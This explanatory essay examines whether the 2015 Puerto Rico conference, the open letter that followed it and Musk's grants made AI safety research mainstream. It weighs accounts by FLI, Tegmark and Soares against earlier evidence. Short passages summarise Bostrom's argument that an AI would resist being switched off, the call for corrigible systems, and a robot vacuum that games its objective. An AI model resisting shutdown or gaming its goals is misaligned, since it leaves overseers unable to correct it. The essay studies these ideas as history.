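# Did the 2015 Puerto Rico conference make AI safety mainstream?

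## The claim and who makes it

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It ranges from ordinary reliability, such as preventing software from crashing or being hacked, to controlling systems smarter than people. AI alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many who work on alignment do so because of extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity.

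The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. On 2–5 January 2015 it held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". About 80 people attended, including AI researchers, executives, economists and legal scholars. The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, with a list of research questions attached. The entrepreneur Elon Musk promised $10 million for such research, and FLI announced the first grants that July. Tegmark and FLI credit these events with turning AI safety from a subject most researchers avoided into mainstream research.

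### What FLI wrote in 2015

Two articles that FLI published in December 2015 already contain most of the claim, in a cautious form. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, wrote that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of the year, "but that all changed quickly". She then listed events since then, including the conference. The list opens with the growing popularity of *Superintelligence*, a book on extinction risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also includes two open letters (the later one about autonomous weapons), many press articles quoting Musk and other famous people, Musk's donation, $15 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the launch of the research company OpenAI with $1 billion. Conn did not rank these events or separate their effects.

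She was also careful about how far opinion had moved. By December, she wrote, many researchers "still aren't worried", though most accepted that it was better to consider safety sooner rather than later. Her evidence was a symposium at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two of the best-known speakers, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of Baidu, thought human-level AI too distant to spend time on. Ng said he was glad that other people studied the ethics of AI but did not want to do it himself. The symposium is weak evidence for a claim about "most" researchers, because its speakers had agreed to appear at an event on the social effects of machine learning, and Conn and two FLI colleagues had helped to organise it.

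That last detail comes from *2015*, FLI's review of its year, published on 31 December. In it, Conn (2015) reported that the *Washington Post* had just named 2015 as the year the "beneficial AI movement went mainstream", and that FLI was grateful "to have helped make this happen". She wrote that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that by its end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". "Everyone" here means the attendees, whom FLI had invited. Their signatures are good evidence that the meeting reached agreement, but they don't show much about the rest of the field.

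The *Post* article, Joel Achenbach's "The A.I. Anxiety" of 27 December, matters more because it looks like an outside verdict. Conn (2015) announced it to FLI's readers the same day in *Who's In Control?*, describing it as a balanced look at AI. She wrote that Achenbach had interviewed Bostrom, Tegmark and several leading AI researchers, and had covered FLI's accomplishments that year. She did not mention any judgement that something had gone mainstream. That judgement first appears in her review four days later, and when Tegmark cited the *Post* in a 2017 book, he wrote that "AI-safety research" had gone mainstream. The change of wording matters because a movement can become mainstream by collecting signatures and press coverage, whereas research becomes mainstream only when people in ordinary research jobs do it. Both versions are FLI's paraphrases of an article for which FLI's president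 was interviewed, so they add little independent support.

### Tegmark's tellings

The first chapter of *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a popular book on the future of AI, gives the fullest account of the claim. Tegmark writes that before 2015, mainstream AI researchers often misunderstood talk of AI risk and dismissed it as "Luddite scaremongering". By his account, a handful of independent thinkers from outside the profession did most of the research on AI risk, with little effect on AI researchers, who were busy making their systems more intelligent. Of the researchers he knew who did have concerns, many hesitated to voice them for fear of looking like "alarmist technophobes". Tegmark thus describes two obstacles, lack of interest and fear for one's reputation, and only the second amounts to a taboo.

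Tegmark also records that at FLI's first meeting, held at his house on 15 March 2014, the thirty or so people present broadly agreed that their first major goal should be to "help make AI-safety research mainstream". The people who later announced this result had therefore set out to produce it. They could still be right, since they knew the events at first hand, but they had a strong motive to see success.

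Tegmark's book dates the start of the change to well before Puerto Rico. In 2014 he and three other scientists, including Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote an op-ed that he says set off a wave of media coverage lasting the rest of the year. Bostrom's book added to the debate. Tegmark writes that "a remarkable consensus emerged" at the conference, but he is unsure why. He suggests the sunshine and the wine, or "that the time was right". If the time was right, another meeting might have had the same effect a little later. His conclusion about January 2015 is only that the movement "had started going mainstream". He goes further only when describing 2017, calling Russell's views "rather mainstream", with many groups around the world pursuing the research Russell advocates.

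Tegmark returns to the conference in the epilogue, "The Tale of the FLI Team", where he says its aim was to move the conversation "from worrying to working" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *Life 3.0*). The idea was to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research projects that could start at once. This aim was more modest than persuading the field that AI might kill everyone, and more achievable, because a researcher can work on a technical problem without having any view about extinction.

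An interview from August 2017, the month the book was published, supports this. Conn told Tegmark that many AI researchers were still telling people not to worry, especially about long-term risks. Tegmark granted that the world's leading researchers "totally disagree" about when superhuman AI might arrive and whether it would be dangerous (Davey, 2017, *Transcript*, published for FLI). So he held both that safety research was mainstream and that the field was split over its most dramatic premise. These views are compatible if "mainstream" describes what researchers do rather than what most of them believe. He also defended near-term work on making computers robust, both as a stepping stone to harder problems and as a way to train a community of researchers. By that standard, a paper on making an image classifier more reliable is part of the success, though someone interested only in extinction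 risk might not count it.

Later retellings are shorter and make a stronger claim. Wiblin and Harris (2022), introducing an interview with Tegmark on the 80,000 Hours podcast, trace the conference and the letter to a New Year's resolution. In their account, Tegmark promised his wife on 1 January 2015 that he would stop complaining about anything unless he put time into fixing it. He had been complaining that people did not take AI safety seriously, so he had to work on "mainstreaming it", and held the conference.

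The date cannot be right. The conference opened on 2 January 2015, and a meeting of 80 people could not have been organised in a day. Tegmark gives the date himself in the interview, so the error is not confined to the programme notes. He also says there that the resolution led him to start FLI, which had existed since the spring of 2014. In *Life 3.0* he describes meeting Russell in June 2014 and then building the organising committee with him. A resolution made in January 2014 would fit all of this, so he was most likely a year out. The mistake barely weakens the claim itself, but it is a reason to prefer the 2015 and 2017 accounts where the versions differ. By 2022 this short version had lost the op-ed and Bostrom's book, and included only Tegmark's resolution and the meeting.

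The boldest and most recent version of the claim appears in *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of The Last Invention, a podcast series on the history of AI. The host, Gregory Warner, says the conference had "an immediate impact", and Tegmark speaks of "mainstreaming AI safety in academia", citing the number of technical safety papers at any large AI conference today. Tegmark says researchers had taken "AI safety" to mean people shouting for AI to stop, and once they saw that it often meant concrete technical work, "much of the taboo kind of melted away". It is unclear whether he credits the meeting or the money. His remark directly follows the story of Musk's $10 million, and in the edited programme "that went a very long way" could refer to either.

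The episode also presents a set of principles, including a promise to avoid racing, which Warner says participants signed after Puerto Rico. These principles come from a second FLI conference, held two years later at Asilomar in California. Bostrom, whom the programme also interviewed, remembers academia having "completely ignored" the subject in the earlier period, whereas Tegmark remembers it as taboo.

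FLI's official chronology, *Our history*, is far more restrained. In it, FLI credits the conference with identifying promising research directions and calls the grants the world's "first peer-reviewed grant programme" for keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial. Neither entry mentions a taboo or the mainstream. General modesty does not explain the omission, since FLI calls the Asilomar principles among the "earliest and most influential" of their kind on the same page. The claim about the grants is also of a different type, because the programme could have been the first even if it had changed nothing.

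### Soares and the "birthplace"

The most quoted phrase about the conference comes from Nate Soares, not FLI. In 2015 Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that worked on alignment before most academics had heard of it. That July, in MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, he wrote that he expected some people to look back on Puerto Rico "as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment". This was a hedged forecast of what others would say, but wikis, including longtermwiki, now repeat the phrase as common opinion. *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, another wiki page, does attribute a related judgement, that the conference was a turning point, to Soares by name.

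Soares did make that related judgement in his own voice, writing that, as far as he could tell, "the turning point occurred in January 2015". A year earlier, by his count, fewer than five people had worked full-time on alignment. He wrote that he arrived in San Juan ready to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a wish to work on them together. This is probably the best single piece of testimony for the claim, because he had expected something else and wrote within months of the event. It is still one man's impression of a gathering whose attendees FLI had selected. Agreement that "many challenges lie ahead" is also much weaker than the proposition he had come prepared to defend.

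Soares had reasons both to present 2015 as a turning point and to credit earlier work. MIRI had received $300,000 directly from FLI's grants and had a part in two collaborative ones, and the post appeared the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser, when a sense of historic momentum was useful. But Soares also wanted donors to know that their earlier money had mattered. Straight after the "birthplace" sentence, he told them that 2015 would look like the beginning only "from the outside", and that much of the momentum could plausibly be traced to early summits, blogs and research. People who quote only the "birthplace" phrase leave out this qualification. Soares is also not fully independent of Tegmark, the other main witness, who thanks him in the acknowledgements of *Life 3.0* for comments on parts of the manuscript.

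One sign of change that Soares listed was that AAAI, the leading scientific society in AI, had hosted its first workshop on safety and ethics. But that workshop took place in the same month as the Puerto Rico conference, so its organisers must have planned it before the conference. This shows how hard it is to tell which changes the conference caused.

### Three claims in one

The story combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. One is that AI safety was taboo before January 2015, meaning that researchers stayed away because they feared for their standing or their funding. If they stayed away because they found the subject uninteresting or premature, then it was neglected, as Bostrom remembers, and any stigma the conference removed would have mattered less than Tegmark thinks.

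Another claim is that AI safety became mainstream afterwards, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that the subject is respectable, so that a researcher can raise it at a conference or in print without being taken for a crank. It can mean that people with regular research jobs at ordinary universities and laboratories work on it and publish in the usual places. Or it can mean that most AI researchers think it is important, which only surveys can establish. A subject can easily be mainstream in one sense but not another. In December 2015, for example, Ng treated safety as respectable but declined to work on it. Tegmark mostly has the first two senses in mind, while a reader who hears that AI safety "went mainstream" may well take it to mean that most of the field now shares the worry.

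The remaining claim is that the conference, the letter and the grants caused the change. This is the hardest claim to test. Bostrom's book, warnings from famous people and rapid progress in AI were all pushing in the same direction at the same time, so showing that things looked different in 2016 is not enough. It would help to find particular researchers who changed their work because of Puerto Rico, or projects that would not have existed without the grants. The Leverhulme centre and OpenAI are hard to classify, since each could be a rival explanation for the change or a result of the conference.

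## AI safety before January 2015

Calling a subject taboo can mean that nobody discusses it, that people discuss it only to dismiss it, or that discussing it puts a career at risk. Accounts of the Puerto Rico conference don't distinguish between these meanings. The most quoted evidence for a taboo is how few people worked on AI safety before 2015, which is consistent with all three.

### A very small field

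Three organisations studied the long-term risks of AI before FLI existed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the oldest, MIRI, to July 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to create a "friendly" AI that could improve itself. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge followed in 2013. MIRI and Bostrom both had roots in transhumanism, a movement that hopes to transform the human body and mind through technology, which set them apart from most AI researchers. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute at about $1 million a year each.

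MIRI's estimate that fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment in mid-2014 seems plausible only if "alignment" means technical work of roughly MIRI's kind, excluding the philosophers and forecasters at Oxford and anyone who studied how to verify ordinary software. MIRI (2016) reported that its own research team had grown from three people to six during 2015. If the same three were at work in mid-2014, the estimate allows for only one other person in the world. The estimate also doesn't explain why so few people did the work. Fear is one possible reason, but so are lack of money and the lack of a well-defined problem, since MIRI released its own technical agenda only in late 2014 and early 2015.

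When GiveWell began to investigate AI risk, it focused on why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. It also asked senior researchers for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, and found most of what it heard unconvincing. GiveWell agreed with Russell that many critics misunderstood the concern. They argued against conscious machines with negative emotions, when the worry was that a system could cause harm by faithfully pursuing a badly specified goal. People who had studied the argument but were afraid to endorse it probably would not have made that mistake.

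David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, remembers that virtually everyone he talked to about the dangers of AI in his early years in the field mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. He decided to enter machine learning after watching Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks in late 2012, and as far as he knows he was the second person to do so largely out of worry about human extinction. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then one of the leading centres for deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. Mostly it was the last. When he told his labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

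Krueger wrote this account about a decade later, and people in any department might have reacted badly to "eat the earth". He also found that his colleagues had no considered view, which is more useful evidence than their reaction because it matches what GiveWell found independently.

### What AI researchers had already discussed

The idea that machines might escape human control is as old as AI research. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, recounts that Alan Turing argued in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some point. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. The field then went through several "AI winters", periods when it failed to deliver on its promises and lost funding. Researchers retreated to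 narrower problems such as vision and speech, and came to see the consequences of success as too remote to discuss.

In 2005 AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave towards people and other machines. Its organisers suggested that all fear of machine intelligence might stem from the idea of autonomous machines with no ethical component. *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) describes the meeting as an attempt to clarify a newly emerging field and to compare ways of building an ethical machine. The symposium was less receptive to superintelligence, and rejected a paper on the ethics and politics of superintelligent machines by Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on such machines in 2002. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard blamed poor reviewing and added that he knew of at least one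 other rejected paper on the practical challenges of intelligent machines. But the organisers invited him to present a poster and a short abstract, so the subject itself was probably not forbidden.

The AAAI panel of 2008–09 is much stronger evidence against a taboo. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, convened it and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Both later helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. In the terms of reference, AAAI told the panel to respond to concerns about the "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and one of its three subgroups took this up. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun, who later developed Google's driverless car. Ng was happy to leave the subject to others in December 2015, but he had sat on an official panel about it six years earlier. Most of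 the members met at Asilomar in February 2009, after months of discussion by email and phone.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They treated predictions of both catastrophe and a technological utopia as "radical" views. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term challenges. Selman later described the mood to Khatchadourian as "it's all academic". But David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup, thought it would be hubris to claim 99 per cent certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

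The panel nevertheless recommended research on how to understand and verify the full range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, so that technical work could estimate how likely and how dangerous each kind was. A second subgroup discussed how machines could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and how to defend against malware that learns. Much of this would count as AI safety today, and a leading scientific society was recommending it six years before Puerto Rico.

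In July 2009, AAAI panel members presented their deliberations at IJCAI, the main international conference on AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists coverage in the *New York Times* and *New Scientist* later that month. The public message was largely reassuring, so the panel may have made it easier for other researchers to ignore extinction risk, though they would have been doing so on the advice of colleagues who had looked at it.

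In early 2014 Horvitz proposed that Stanford host a hundred-year programme of studies on AI's effects on society, and Stanford accepted in June. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the programme to the AAAI panel and included "loss of control of AI systems" among its topics. Horvitz asked what research would help people understand and address the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence. He was still cautious, and thought the research might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible.

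### Growing attention in 2013 and 2014

By then Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, was raising the long-term question with other AI researchers. In August 2013 he chaired a panel at IJCAI in Beijing, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* paid for it. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, he called success in AI the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last event". He then asked what the best and worst cases were, and what researchers should do now. The speakers included Thrun; Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI; and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute.

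Another speaker, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, wrote an account later that month, *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013). She remembers about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" discussion, including an argument over whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. The panel was late on a Friday, after the last contributed talk, and the speakers had wondered whether anyone would come. The hall was full, more so than for many of the plenary sessions. The turnout shows curiosity rather than agreement, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers were afraid to be associated with the subject.

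Russell's op-ed with Tegmark, Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek followed in spring 2014. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* was prompted by a Hollywood film. It argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". It also complained that little serious research was being done on the question outside four non-profit institutes: MIRI, FLI, and the centres at Oxford and Cambridge. Three of the op-ed's four writers had ties to these institutes. Tegmark ran FLI. He, Hawking and Russell also sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014).

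Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. The book's argument has four main steps:

- An AI about as capable as a person could start to improve itself, and might move from human level to far beyond it very quickly.
- Great intelligence would not bring human values with it. A machine could be flexible in its methods and rigid about its final goal.
- Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. In Bostrom's example, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips.
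- People therefore need a way to control such a machine before they build it, and finding one may take longer than building the machine.

AI researchers mostly disliked the book, though some of them engaged with it. That October, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a critical review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), which disputed in particular that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to build into a machine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more dismissive. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told worried people to "relax" and attributed their fears to misunderstandings about how far AI had come. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published days after the Puerto Rico conference, praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current AI but objected that he had barely addressed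 Bostrom's ideas. Krueger recalls that the book annoyed virtually all AI researchers, and that they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. But he thinks the book started discussions that would otherwise have come much later.

Famous people then raised the same concern. At an MIT symposium in October 2014, Musk called AI possibly mankind's "biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to "summoning the demon", as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. That December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as quoted in The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right*. Scientific American has attributed the warnings of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates to Tegmark's initiative. This is plausible for Hawking, who had co-written with Tegmark, but Musk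 and Gates had both recommended Bostrom's book, which may have influenced them instead. Tegmark deserves some of the credit for the attention AI safety received in 2014, but his conference can't have caused it because it hadn't happened yet.

Two insiders confirm that opinion was already changing. After seeing signs in 2014 that interest in AI safety was rising, MIRI planned to enlarge its research team, which qualifies Soares's view that January 2015 was the turning point. Selman, who co-chaired the sceptical panel and so was well placed to notice the shift, gives a reason for it in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides that FLI hosts, apparently from his Puerto Rico talk. He recalls that in 2009 AI researchers found outsiders' warnings too alarmist. Five years later sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of them, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. If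 these were his conference slides, he was describing a change that had happened before the meeting began.

### Fear for reputation

AI researchers did discuss AI safety, and most of them dismissed it. There is some evidence, though weaker, that the subject was risky for a career. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away to avoid being confused with "flaky, crackpot" types. Krueger kept a low profile at the start of his master's degree because he was unsure how people would react to his concerns.

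The best explanation of this fear comes from Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University who received one of the 2015 grants. His *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) traces the fear to the AI winters. The field had lost its reputation and funding because of careless promises, so researchers learned to avoid anything that looked like hype or lay outside science. On this account, the stigma applied to speculation about superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, but not to work on making systems reliable, which the AAAI panel had openly recommended.

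The risk probably also depended on rank. Horvitz, an AAAI president, and Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, could raise the subject without being taken for cranks, but that is little evidence that a graduate student could. In early 2015 Krueger defended the "alarmists" on his research group's mailing list against Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors and a leader of the field, who thought such fears came from reading too much science fiction. The thread ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. Krueger describes mockery in these years, but no professional punishment such as losing a position or a grant.

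Any stigma also outlasted the conference. When Bostrom spoke at AAAI's 2016 meeting in Phoenix, Conitzer saw a number of people complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility.

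## The conference, the letter and the grants in 2015

In 2014 an AI researcher could work on reliable software without the embarrassment that speculating about superintelligence could bring. In 2015 FLI included both topics in a conference programme, a letter, a research agenda and a grant competition.

### Three days in San Juan

FLI built the conference around four themes: AI and the law, AI and economics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the long-term future of intelligence. The timetable in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) begins with an overview talk on each theme, followed by a three-hour session on each with short talks and a panel discussion. Participants spent the early afternoons in small groups on the beach. The economics session dealt with jobs, and the legal session with driverless cars, weapons and financial systems. In the session on human-level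 AI, the organisers put off all questions about machines' goals and ethics until later that day.

The later session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was the only one devoted to superintelligence, a subject that many AI researchers found disreputable. It took up roughly a quarter of the meeting. Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave the talks. The panel included Yudkowsky of MIRI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind.

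FLI admitted no journalists and told participants not to share anyone's remarks without permission. It also kept the conference secret until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, an early 2015 post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with MIRI's supporters. The privacy would have helped anyone afraid of looking like a crank, though many private meetings follow the same rules. The post's writer looked forward to "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream". The word "another" shows that at least one sympathetic observer thought 2014 had been such a year too, which weakens the claim that Puerto Rico started the change.

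FLI's participant list has 77 names, though its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79. About 20 of those listed belonged to FLI, MIRI or the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, and 11 worked for Google or DeepMind. All three DeepMind founders came, as did Ilya Sutskever, a neural-network researcher then at Google, and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, are in neither the list nor the group photograph, and nor is Andrew Ng. The conference drew a good part of the AI establishment, but few leaders of deep learning, which was then transforming the field.

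The organising committee was at least as distinguished as the guests. Its 11 members included the two chairs of the AAAI panel of 2008–09, the president of IJCAI, the DeepMind founders, and Russell and Google's Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Their involvement gave the meeting much of its standing. They had agreed to it before the conference took place, so the conference can't have persuaded them that the subject was respectable, but it could have persuaded others who saw their names on it. The 2005 AAAI symposium had rejected Bill Hibbard's paper on superintelligent machines, but in 2015 he was a guest alongside AAAI's president.

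FLI's annual report thanks Tallinn for having "single handedly funded" the conference. FLI's conference spending for the whole year was about 5 per cent of $2.9 million, or $145,000, so the meeting was cheap for what it set off. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Two versions of an article by the Cambridge centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, differ on who organised the conference. The version published by the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH names both institutes, while the version on FLI's site, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), names only FLI. The FLI version seems more accurate, since the Cambridge centre also named FLI as the organiser in *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015).

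Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) also lists itself as an organiser and "technical agenda author". It has a fair claim to part of the agenda, because Daniel Dewey, a research fellow there, wrote the research priorities document with Russell and Tegmark, though János Kramár and Richard Mallah of FLI had major input into the first draft. A small network of people with overlapping posts, conveniently called "FLI", produced the conference and its documents.

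### A letter that asked for little

The 2015 open letter is four paragraphs long. Its signatories note that AI is making steady progress and could bring huge benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. They recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They cite the AAAI panel as a precedent. They do not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and the only hint of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls". They also do not ask anyone to slow down or regulate AI. The press made the letter sound more alarming, as in Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*.

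The letter's wording helps explain why the list of signatories grew so quickly. In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Cambridge centre counted just over 70 signatories on 11 January, about as many as attended the conference. There were nearly 7,000 by the time *AI Magazine*, AAAI's journal, printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI reported 8,600 for the year, and its page for the letter now shows 11,251. These totals do not measure opinion among AI researchers, because the signatories also included journalists, film-makers and health-care workers.

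The letter reached further into the field than the conference had. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed it, though none of them had been in Puerto Rico, and so did Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel. Ng is not among the names that *AI Magazine* printed.

But signing the letter did not mean that a researcher was worried about AI. Bengio signed, though early that year he was telling Krueger that fears of AI came from too much science fiction. Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford, also signed. In *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), a collection of short essays by leading AI researchers, he wrote that he did not regard AI as an imminent existential risk. He was concerned that famous people outside the field were saying it was without knowing what AI could do. The signatures are good evidence that well-known researchers would publicly support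 research on "robust and beneficial" AI, but not that they thought AI might kill everyone, because the signatories were not asked about that.

### What the research agenda contained

The letter came with a longer document that gave "robust and beneficial" a technical meaning. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), whose *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* shares the letter's title, begin with short-term questions. Some are about wages, unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and who should pay when a driverless car crashes. The computer science comes under four headings:

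- **Verification** means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted.
- **Security** means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

The difference between verification and validity matters most for alignment. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements". Even a correct proof may offer no protection if the assumptions are false in the real world or the designers wrote the wrong requirements. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, when its designers should have asked for a clean floor. The robot can succeed by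 emptying its dirt container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt repeatedly.

The long-term part applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes it difficult for a formal system to prove that a similar successor is reliable. Validity becomes harder because nobody can write down human values in full, so a system might have to infer them from what people do. For security, researchers might need to design "containers" that stop a dangerous system from affecting the outside world. On control, Russell and colleagues repeat Bostrom's argument about machines that avoid being switched off, and call for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction.

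"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues that research on long-term AI safety is justified because few people could confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible. It does not claim that human-level AI is likely, and it compares a modest research budget to home insurance. It leaves the intelligence explosion until last and introduces it with the AAAI panel's sceptical verdict. A researcher who thought Bostrom was probably wrong could accept all this.

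The agenda included both driverless cars and problems that MIRI had worked on for years, and it described them in terms that computer scientists already used. It probably raised the standing of alignment research more than the letter did, because it gave people something specific to work on.

### Where the money went

Musk's $10 million donation became public on 15 January, four days after the Cambridge centre reported the letter. FLI says the letter moved him to give it. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), Kumar quotes him as saying that leading researchers had called AI safety important and that he agreed. The letter explains the timing of his donation better than his motive, since he had compared AI to a demon three months earlier and already advised the Cambridge centre. The conference and the letter gave him a group of credible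 researchers to fund.

FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants. In *AI grant results* (2015), Tegmark reported about 300 applications asking for a total of roughly $100 million. Reviewers invited about the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about 12 per cent of the applicants and about half of the finalists.

The second funder was the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had set up to find promising causes for large donations. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, partly because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and partly because of the terms of Musk's donation. FLI had to distribute Musk's money in equal parts of $2 million a year for three years, so it could not spend the full $6 million if it funded any project that lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's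 contribution let FLI fund shorter projects and still spend all of Musk's money.

FLI has given the total as $7.1 million, as about $7 million and, on the page for its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, as $6.5 million. The 37 awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, an average of about $181,000. That average is misleading because $1.5 million went to one AI policy research centre, which Bostrom led and Oxford and Cambridge shared. The other 36 grants averaged about $145,000, generally over two or three years, and the median of all 37 was $125,000. One of the smaller grants gave $49,310 to AI Impacts, a MIRI project on forecasting AI. Katja Grace explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this was enough to pay a part-time researcher for about a year (Grace, 2015).

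The largest award for a single research project, $342,727, went to Russell for work on value alignment. MIRI received $250,000 to study how to align superintelligence with human interests. Other winners studied how to verify the software in physical machines such as cars, how AI might threaten the financial system, and how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Only two of the 37 project titles contain the word "superintelligence", though other projects, including Bostrom's centre, addressed the same concern.

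Of the 37 people who led the winning projects, 14 had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and those 14 received just over half of the money. The competition also reached 23 people who had not attended. Some of them had worked on AI risk for years, but others were established computer scientists, such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Percy Liang of Stanford.

### What Open Philanthropy thought of the grants

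Open Philanthropy wrote the most useful assessment of the programme, but its criticisms are more credible than its praise because its staff were not neutral. Howie Lempel, the officer in charge of the grant, had been at the conference. Dewey, who had helped write the research agenda and run the competition, later joined Open Philanthropy and took part in its review of the results. FLI staff also read both write-ups before publication.

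Open Philanthropy was impressed by the conference, the overall quality of the proposals and the review panel's decisions. It called the competition the first set of grants that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. But it also found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than FLI's summary of the first round had led it to expect, and it thought the schedule was too tight and the guidance to applicants sometimes unclear. Reviewers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and five of the final awards fell between $98,000 and $101,000, so some applicants probably adjusted their budgets in response. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets had helped to drive away some strong proposals from leading institutions, and that this might be why deep learning was under-represented. That under-representation was a serious weakness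 in a programme meant to bring safety into the mainstream of AI, because deep learning was the field's most active area.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects' results about eighteen months after they began. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These counts are weak evidence of how much of the work was new. Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway as AI safety. It also thought that eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, and that these people would probably have pursued similar projects without the grants.

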